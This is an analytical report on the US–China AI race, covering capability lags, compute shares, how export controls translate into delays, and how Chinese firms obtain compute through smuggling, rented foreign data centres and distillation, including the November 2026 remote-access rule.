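Most of these comparisons date a model from its release, but the company's own staff may have had it for weeks by then. Anthropic employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave access to selected partners. American companies also tend to do more safety testing before a release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the real lead. Chinese companies may hold models back too, and outsiders can't reliably date either side's unreleased models.

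The lags above measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A planner may care more about how long China will take to match the best American model. In July, scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's scale at 161 and projected that Chinese models would reach that score around March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. That is about twice the lag given above for K3, and it assumes that Chinese progress continues at its recent pace.

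Capability scores also leave out price. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. A company choosing a model for routine work may care more about price than about a capability lead of a few months.

### Compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch bases these estimates on customs records and data on domestic production. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so China's share is unlikely to rise quickly without foreign chips.

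The other common method is to count known data centres, which is harder in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) used such counts and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds, because little information about the country's computing infrastructure is public. Customs records are less affected by this secrecy, but smugglers falsify them or bypass customs altogether.

Both methods also show where chips are, but not who uses them. Compute that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia's share, and some of the American 72 per cent serves customers in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on, so ownership records don't show who uses them either.

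Having seven times the compute does not make a country's models seven times better. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its much less certain estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is 5 × 10²⁶, over 100 times as many. Grok 4 came out four months earlier and scored only about two points higher on Epoch's index. But extra compute also lets a country run more experiments and serve more users at once, which a model's score does not measure.

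### Which measure each side prefers

Supporters of strict controls usually start with compute, as Feith does. The American advantage is widest there, and chip controls affect compute most directly. On models, they tend to cite lags measured in months and tests by outside evaluators, which suggest that Chinese developers are still behind.

Critics of the controls prefer to measure the lead by leaderboards and percentage gaps. A gap of 3 per cent, for example, led Lea to doubt that the United States could keep its technological supremacy. If Chinese models are almost as good despite years of restrictions, the restrictions look ineffective. But a narrow gap can also support the case for tighter rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and if he is right, part of K3's strength came from American models.

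Those who want to sell more American technology abroad measure the lead by market share, as Krishnan does, because they expect a country to keep its influence if others build on its systems. Writers who prioritize domestic growth look at adoption, since a better model brings few benefits until people use it.

Anthropic's Amodei argues that American companies can slow down for safety only by as many months as they lead China, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of them had a clear answer.

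## The argument that restricting compute buys time

Feith and other supporters of strict controls care about the compute gap because they expect it to turn into a gap in models. Their argument has four premises:

1. More compute yields better models.
2. Export controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers have.
3. Developers with less compute reach a given capability later.
4. The delay lasts long enough to matter.

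The argument holds only if all four are true. Most of the dispute is about the third, because Chinese models trail American ones by less than the compute gap would suggest.

### More compute yields better models

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Models improved greatly over the same period, but developers also found better algorithms and data, so the trend alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from compute.

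Comparing models within one family isolates the effect better. DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on answers from its own R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that on AIME, a school mathematics competition, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent, the 14-billion version 70, the 7-billion version 56 and the 1.5-billion version 29. Larger models take more compute to train and run, so compute clearly helped, though going from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters added only three points.

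Compute also helps after training. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that they do better when they can use more compute for this. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, translated by Momentum Works, suggests that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sees no ceiling to the scaling of language models. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it when it reported on the leak (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

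The argument assumes only that the same team would do better with more compute. This is much easier to defend than the claim that the developer with the most compute always has the best model. Grok 4, for instance, used far more compute than Kimi K2 Thinking but was only slightly ahead of it.

### How far controls reduce China's compute

In December 2025, just before news broke that the administration would allow H200 sales to China, the Institute for Progress published *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimated that if no American chips reached China, legally or through smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would.

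The range is so wide because of number formats. A chip stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits. An 8-bit format such as FP8 can distinguish at most 256 values, and a 4-bit format such as FP4 only 16. Shorter numbers need simpler circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them each second, but with larger rounding errors. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can calculate in FP8 but not in FP4. Blackwell chips can do both. The best Blackwell chip, the B300, performs about 5,000 trillion operations a second in FP8 and 15,000 trillion in FP4, compared with the H200's 1,979 trillion in FP8. The B300 is therefore two and a half times as fast as the H200 if the developer needs eight bits, and seven and a half times as fast if four are enough.

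The figure of 21 applies if developers calculate in FP8, and the figure of 49 applies if they use FP4 wherever their chips allow it. Khan and colleagues treat about 70 per cent of American compute as capable of FP4. If FP4 triples the speed of that part, total American compute grows by a factor of 0.3 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4, while Huawei's chips gain nothing. Multiplying 21 by 2.4 gives about 50, close to the published 49.

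Unlimited H200 sales would shrink the American advantage dramatically:

| American advantage in compute produced in 2026 | FP8 | FP4 where possible |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, smallest effect modelled | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, largest effect modelled | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

The paper's summary gives a range of 6.7 to 1.2 times for unlimited sales, but the lowest figure in the body is 1.3. The body also applies the FP4 assumption to both pairs of figures, apparently because one sentence is missing the word "not". The table follows the only reading that fits the arithmetic.

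In late 2025 the FP8 column was more realistic. According to the paper, no leading developer was known to have trained a large model using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed. For inference, a Hopper chip can store a model's parameters in FP4 and calculate in FP8. This captures much of FP4's benefit, because memory is usually the bottleneck.

The H200 rows depend on how much China would buy. They assume that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have on Blackwell chips, with up to $15 billion in state subsidies, and that some smuggling would continue. They also assume no cap on sales, although the Commerce Department has considered sales case by case. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

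Limiting the quality of chips without limiting their number would achieve much less, because a developer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate that loosening the rules could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios match the B300's advantage over the H20 and the H200, respectively, on the Commerce Department's processing score.

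According to Khan and colleagues' data, it takes 2.25 H200 servers to match the FP8 speed of one B300 server. Together, those H200 servers cost 23 per cent more, need 125 per cent more networking equipment and use 52 per cent more power. In a typical training cluster, servers make up 71 per cent of the cost, networking 19 per cent and energy 10 per cent, so an H200 cluster costs about 45 per cent more overall. Khan and colleagues themselves estimate around 50 per cent. A government that considered AI vital could afford that, so controls need to limit the number of chips as well as their quality.

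The actual American advantage in compute is well below 21 to one. Epoch AI's ratio of about seven to one covers several years and includes chips that China bought legally. Smuggled chips narrow the gap further. The controls have therefore left China with much less compute than the United States, but far more than its own factories could have supplied.

Chinese executives have complained about the shortage. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, quotes two of them. Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that limited chips and computing resources were the most severe problem, and that tighter American controls would widen the gap in AI adoption in the short term. Liang said in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Executives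 have some reason to blame a foreign government for their difficulties, but these remarks are more credible because they hardly fit Beijing's message of self-reliance.

Allen also thinks it is possible, "perhaps even likely", that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips if the Biden administration hadn't blocked exports. He gives no calculation, and elsewhere in the testimony he warns against hasty claims about what would have happened without controls. At the prices he quotes, a million leading chips cost between $25 billion and $60 billion. By comparison, DeepSeek's first outside funding round, a record for a Chinese technology start-up, raised $7 billion. A very large Chinese company or the state might have paid for such a cluster, so it seems fair to call this outcome possible, but Allen doesn't offer enough evidence to call it likely.

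### From a compute ratio to a delay

Suppose the compute that frontier developers use grows g-fold each year. A follower has R times less, but its compute grows at the same rate. It reaches the frontier's present level after L years, when its growth has made up for the initial ratio. That happens when g^L = R, so

L = log R / log g

With R = 10 and g = 4, the lag is 1 / 0.602, or 1.66 years, which is about 20 months. Epoch's current estimate of g is 5, which shortens it to 17 months. The table gives the lag in months for several ratios:

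| Follower's disadvantage (R) | g = 5 | g = 4 | g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 7 | 15 | 17 | 25 |
| 10 | 17 | 20 | 30 |
| 21 | 23 | 26 | 40 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, large differences in compute produce fairly modest delays. At the current growth rate, halving a rival's compute delays the rival by only about five months.

The delay a policy causes is the difference between two rows of the table. If unlimited H200 sales would lower the American advantage from 21 times to 4 times, then at g = 5 banning them would cause a delay of about 12 months. This estimate is probably too high, because the ratios describe one year's production. Developers also use chips from earlier years, so the ratio in total compute would change less.

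If frontier training compute grew more slowly, the same compute gap would mean a longer delay, and there are reasons to expect slower growth. Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Runs of more than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, and on current trends the longest will reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. The top developers have also expanded faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, and Epoch AI notes that this gets harder once they hold a large share of it. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold disadvantage would put a developer two and a half years behind.

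### Why the measured lag is shorter

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. If compute grows fivefold a year (g = 5), the formula gives the same delay for a follower with only 2.6 times less compute. The formula makes three assumptions, none of which holds exactly: capability depends on compute alone, both sides' compute grows equally fast, and R compares the compute the two developers put into their models.

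The biggest omission is progress in methods. RAND reports that, over 12 years, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. A Chinese developer therefore doesn't need as much compute as OpenAI used a year ago to match OpenAI's model of a year ago. If methods improve h-fold a year and both sides can use them, the lag becomes

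L = log R / log (g × h)

With R = 10, g = 5 and h = 2.8, the lag is a little over ten months instead of 17. The lag will be longer if American developers keep some of their methods secret.

Followers can also make their compute go further by copying other models through distillation. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this probably narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold. If distillation makes Chinese compute go three times as far, R falls from 10 to 3.3 and the lag falls to between five and six months. The measured lag of seven months lies between the results for those two values of R. The inputs are too rough for this to confirm the formula, but a large compute gap is clearly compatible with a short lag in models.

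The choice of R also matters. National totals include chips that run shopping recommendations or serve foreign customers, and American developers divide the rest among themselves. A Chinese developer's compute disadvantage against any one American rival may therefore be larger or smaller than China's disadvantage against the United States. Epoch found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

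### Whether efficiency can replace compute

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model at the level of GPT-4, for $5.6 million. It then offered R1 at 4 per cent of the price of OpenAI's comparable model, and technology shares fell sharply. Some critics concluded that the export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

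The $5.6 million reported for DeepSeek's V3 covered only the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that such runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12 per cent of the equivalent spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. If DeepSeek divided its spending similarly, the research compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek had also bought 10,000 A100 chips before the controls, and it trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to export to China until October 2023. V3 was therefore a poor test of what a developer can do once the controls take full effect.

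More recent models are better evidence of efficiency. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each fragment of text, a design called a mixture of experts. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that its main training run took a little over 2 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming that Moonshot used about as much text as another Chinese developer had disclosed. That is less than a twentieth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which came out a year earlier. Yet scaling01 estimates that K3 was only about five months behind the American frontier.

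The usual reply is that American companies can adopt the same efficiencies and apply them to more chips. If a new method halves everyone's costs, a tenfold compute gap is still tenfold. This argument is strongest for published methods, and Chinese developers publish many of theirs. But Liang reportedly told investors that American companies take cost less seriously because they don't have to cut it. If so, they may be slow to adopt methods whose main benefit is saving money.

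A stronger reply is that finding efficiencies also takes compute. Researchers have to test whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one, and most ideas fail. Denain and Wu's figures support this. MiniMax and Z.ai spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final training runs, even though they could learn from the leaders. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while the two Chinese companies spent $141 million and $216 million over similar periods. Epoch adds that some innovations save proportionally more compute in larger models, which helps rich developers most. Google and OpenAI produced many of the biggest advances, including the transformer design behind today's language models and the first reasoning models.

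The same spending figures can also support the critics' case. If most research money goes on finding out what works, a follower can avoid much of that spending by learning from others. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits that explanation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. In the leaked transcript, Liang says that labelling high-quality data is a bottleneck that neither money nor chips would remove quickly. He also says that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. That may be true of the early stages, but researchers still need large tests later.

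Efficiency gains therefore shorten the delay considerably, but they would eliminate it only if Chinese developers kept finding gains that their American rivals couldn't copy. Nothing so far suggests that Chinese developers can do this.

### Concentrating scarce chips in one run

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, makes a different objection, that national chip totals are misleading because China needs only a "critical mass" of chips in one place for one developer to match the best American models. The paper projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips. Harithas thought China could assemble that many and possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

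Chip counts overstate China's computing power. About 1.9 million of the Chinese total were H20s and a planned successor. At 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, 1.9 million H20s would amount to 285,000 H100e. Huawei also has not concentrated its own chips on anything near the American scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has 1.5 million, and Epoch expects a Meta site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Harithas predicted that China would hide its largest clusters, so it may have larger sites than those known.

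China does seem able to complete a single large training run. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that 50,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips could complete a run the size of K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s, a version of the B300, would need about five days. The delivery company Meituan says it has already trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, although that run used about half as much computation as K3's and the model ranks below the leading ones.

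The difficulty is supplying compute for the work around the final training run. That run may take a fifth or less of a model programme's compute, so the developer needs a large cluster for much of a year. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a mostly Chinese-made K3 would require 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips. Dedicating those chips to one developer leaves every other developer with fewer for its own experiments. In the leaked transcript, Liang complains that China spreads its resources over far too many companies building the same thing, and he expects only three or four to survive. Until then, concentrating those resources would require the government to choose which company to favour.

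Limited compute constrains Chinese developers more in research, which repeatedly needs a large cluster, than in serving users. Huawei's chips compete better at inference, where roughly three to five of them can replace one Nvidia GB300, than at training, where it takes eight to ten. DeepSeek reportedly has about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that these could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day if they mostly ran the smaller version of V4. Demand from DeepSeek's paying customers is perhaps 3 to 10 trillion a day. A Chinese developer can therefore serve users on Huawei chips and save its Nvidia chips for training.

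Harithas expects concentrating chips to stop working eventually. If a frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030, China could no longer assemble enough from smuggled chips, weaker chips bought legally and its own production. The critical-mass objection therefore applies mainly to the next few years, when supporters of controls most want a lead.

### Whether the delay lasts long enough

As long as the ratio of US to Chinese compute stays the same, so does China's lag. If controls keep China seven months behind in 2026 and nothing else changes, China will still be seven months behind in 2028. It can make up those months if it closes the compute gap.

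Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029, because Chinese companies cannot quickly expand chip production while controls remain in place. It is much less certain about later years. Epoch AI also estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

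Controls also take years to show their full effect. Developers have typically trained frontier models on each generation of chips for about four years, so the A100s and H800s that China bought before the rules tightened remained useful long afterwards. A large shipment of H200s would likewise keep helping China even if Washington later banned further sales.

AI that speeds up AI research could make even a short lead more valuable. A developer with better models and more chips could make its next improvements sooner, so the capability gap might grow even if the compute ratio stayed the same. Epoch judged in April 2026 that such gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. DeepSeek is pursuing the same effect, and Liang reportedly wants each model to be useful first of all to the people building the next one.

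Without that kind of acceleration, a seven-month lead is short for many purposes. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so if a country started one when it reached a new capability, its rival would catch up before the data centre was finished.

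## How Chinese firms get around the limits: smuggling, renting and distillation

Chinese developers use more compute than they can legally import or buy from domestic factories. They get some of it from finished chips smuggled into China and rent some from foreign data centres. They also save compute through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. Smuggling breaks American law, but distillation generally does not, and until November 2026 most companies believed that renting was legal too.

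### Estimating the smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved a median of 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. By comparison, the H20s that China bought legally before the April 2025 ban totalled about 220,000 H100e. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total compute at the median, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end.

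One of Epoch's two methods starts with diversion, when chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch listed every case made public by prosecutors or journalists, for a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of that. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China, but the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

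Epoch then lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. In a simplified version of the calculation, counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100e. Taking off 20 per cent for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. If they detect 80 per cent, it is 191,000, and if they detect 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million. Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate, for which Epoch has little direct evidence. Its central guess of 25 per cent draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

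The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e. The two results are close, but both rely on press reports, and some of the same chips probably appear in both.

Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the sellers' figures unreliable. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. Epoch borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS, and the ChinaTalk analyst built on CNAS's 2024 figure, so the rough agreement among the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems.

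Trade records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials than from Chinese ones, because China does not forbid the sale of these chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade statistics can also differ for other reasons, such as how each country classifies goods or records their origin.

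### Megaspeed and the inquiry into Nvidia

Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. According to press reports cited by Epoch, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so did not necessarily go to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

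The US government began investigating suspected chip diversion to China in 2024. According to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?*, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and later inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them controlled American technology, which the department will normally refuse. The department cited a significant risk of diversion, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. One of the seven companies belongs to Alibaba, which denies diverting chips and plans to challenge the listing. Megaspeed also denies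 wrongdoing.

In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, while Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told lawmakers that diversion was "a fact", Quartz reported. On 3 December 2026 Huang testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, which NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls his first acknowledgement of the smuggling. Huang also said that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He admitted that he hadn't told Nvidia's board or the government about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence,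 which China denies, and in November the attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion.

Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken the law, and said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any. The Business Times points out that export law treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as knowledge, so the legal question goes beyond what he knew.

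Other claims remain allegations. At the hearing, Elizabeth Warren cited reports that Megaspeed's chips were turning up at a data-centre project in Shanghai and that the Commerce Department had muzzled its investigators (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Megaspeed case. A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia had asked to meet an investigator in August 2025, saying Kessler had given it permission to make contact. The department says it enforces the rules by the book, and Nvidia says it routinely consults officials. Outlook India reported in November that no congressional inquiry had established improper influence.

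The case also shows that enforcement can be slow, since about 17 months passed between the inspection and the Entity List decision. By the government's account, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), which reports a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, dates a decision to block sales to October. But Teter said he may not have told Nvidia's customers in Southeast Asia about that decision, so some of them may have kept supplying Megaspeed.

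### Renting chips abroad

Since 2023 a company based in China has needed an American licence to obtain advanced AI chips, even through a foreign subsidiary. The Commerce Department confirmed this in May 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026). Renting time on another firm's chips was different, because the department had long advised that supplying computing power as a service did not count as an export.

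Renting became a major source of compute for Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress estimates that it could account for a quarter of China's total compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models in Southeast Asia in 2025.

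Kimi K3, the model that led some observers to conclude that China had caught up, also seems to have depended on rented chips. In an interview with the Hindustan Times, *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk said the White House had stated that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. If so, controls on shipments alone didn't keep American hardware from Moonshot, and K3 is poor evidence of what Chinese developers can do without it.

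### The November 2026 rule

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that the centre supplies, or will supply, more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, which The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts to 758 H100s. A training run the size of K3's would take more than two years on that many chips, at the H100 speeds given earlier. The limit applies across networked data centres, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting one training run between them. Smaller amounts of rented compute remain available without a licence and could be useful for inference.

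Sellers must collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including how it checks who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide this evidence, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

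The rule still has some gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Officials will consider applications from data centres case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented compute. The department now says that its 2023 rules already restricted some rental to Chinese companies. A court might disagree, which gives supporters a reason to pass the act even though the rule is in force.

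### What distillation adds

A good answer from an expensive model can be reused many times as training data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (NDTV), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this case and finds that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. It also finds that Beijing encourages distillation to put cheaper AI into factories. An earlier Reuters review, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

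In September 2026 US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that the accusation came from three security agencies and named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Anthropic had earlier accused its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers.

At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a US official. American companies also use distillation, often to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over permission and scale, and over whether breaching a company's terms of service amounts to theft.

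Sources also disagree on how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Epoch AI compared distillation with other ways a developer short of compute might keep up, such as copying richer rivals' methods. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But richer developers can invent and copy methods too, while the developer with the weaker model gains most from distillation.

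Distillation also takes fairly little data. Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But distilled models may do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and reasoning models usually still need large-scale trial and error of their own. American companies can also withhold their best models, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Epoch therefore doubts that distillation can close a tenfold compute gap, though it calls its evidence patchy.

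### Do leaks show that containment fails?

Critics say the leaks show that controls don't work. Supporters reply that the leaks explain why the American lead is so small, and that closing them would widen it. The formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold a year. Closing a leak that multiplies Chinese developers' effective compute by m would add log m / log 14 years to their lag.

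| Channel closed | Assumed contribution | Added lag |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | A third of the chips in China, so m = 1.5 | 2 months |
| Renting | A quarter of all Chinese compute, so m = 1.33 | 1 month |
| Distillation | Compute goes three times as far, so m = 3 | 5 months |

Stopping all three would add about eight months, roughly doubling the current lag. The supporters' explanation is therefore plausible, but more than half the effect comes from distillation, which chip controls don't address. The figures for smuggling and renting may be too low for the best developers, who probably get more than an average share of these chips. The distillation figure is the least certain. If distillation only doubled effective compute, stopping it would add about three months.

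Large-scale evasion makes the controls less effective, as critics say, but they still make compute scarcer and more expensive. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if they could easily get the chips legally. The Business Times reports a fair objection from those who favour selling to China, that smuggling cases prove that chips get past the controls but not that tighter controls would stop them.

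The November rule could test both positions. If it sharply reduces renting and Chinese models released in late 2027 and 2028 fall further behind, that would favour the supporters. If renting falls but the lag stays the same, the critics will have the better case, unless smuggling has made up the difference. If renting hardly falls, that would show only that this rule had failed. Researchers would also have to account for licensed H200 sales and Huawei's output, both of which could hide the effect.

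Other evidence could arrive sooner. A rising premium for smuggled chips would suggest that supply was tightening, unless demand had grown. A smaller gap in the Malaysian trade data would mean little if a similar gap appeared in another country's data. The best test for distillation would be whether Chinese models fall behind mainly in skills for which American companies restrict access to their strongest models. K3's poor results on cyber tasks fit that pattern, but Moonshot may not have trained it for them.

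### Staff, tracking and foreign help

Even a well-written rule needs officials to assess licence applications, trace who owns the data centres' customers and visit the sites. Members of both parties say the export agency lacks experts, according to The Business Times. The November rule passes some of this work to chip sellers, but they profit from the sales they are supposed to question, so someone still has to check their work.

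Tracking chips could show officials which sites to visit. Nvidia says it has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and the Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Huang told senators that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. Software can't report from a server that is switched off, so physical checks would still matter. Tracking also does little about renting, because a rented chip can be at its declared location.

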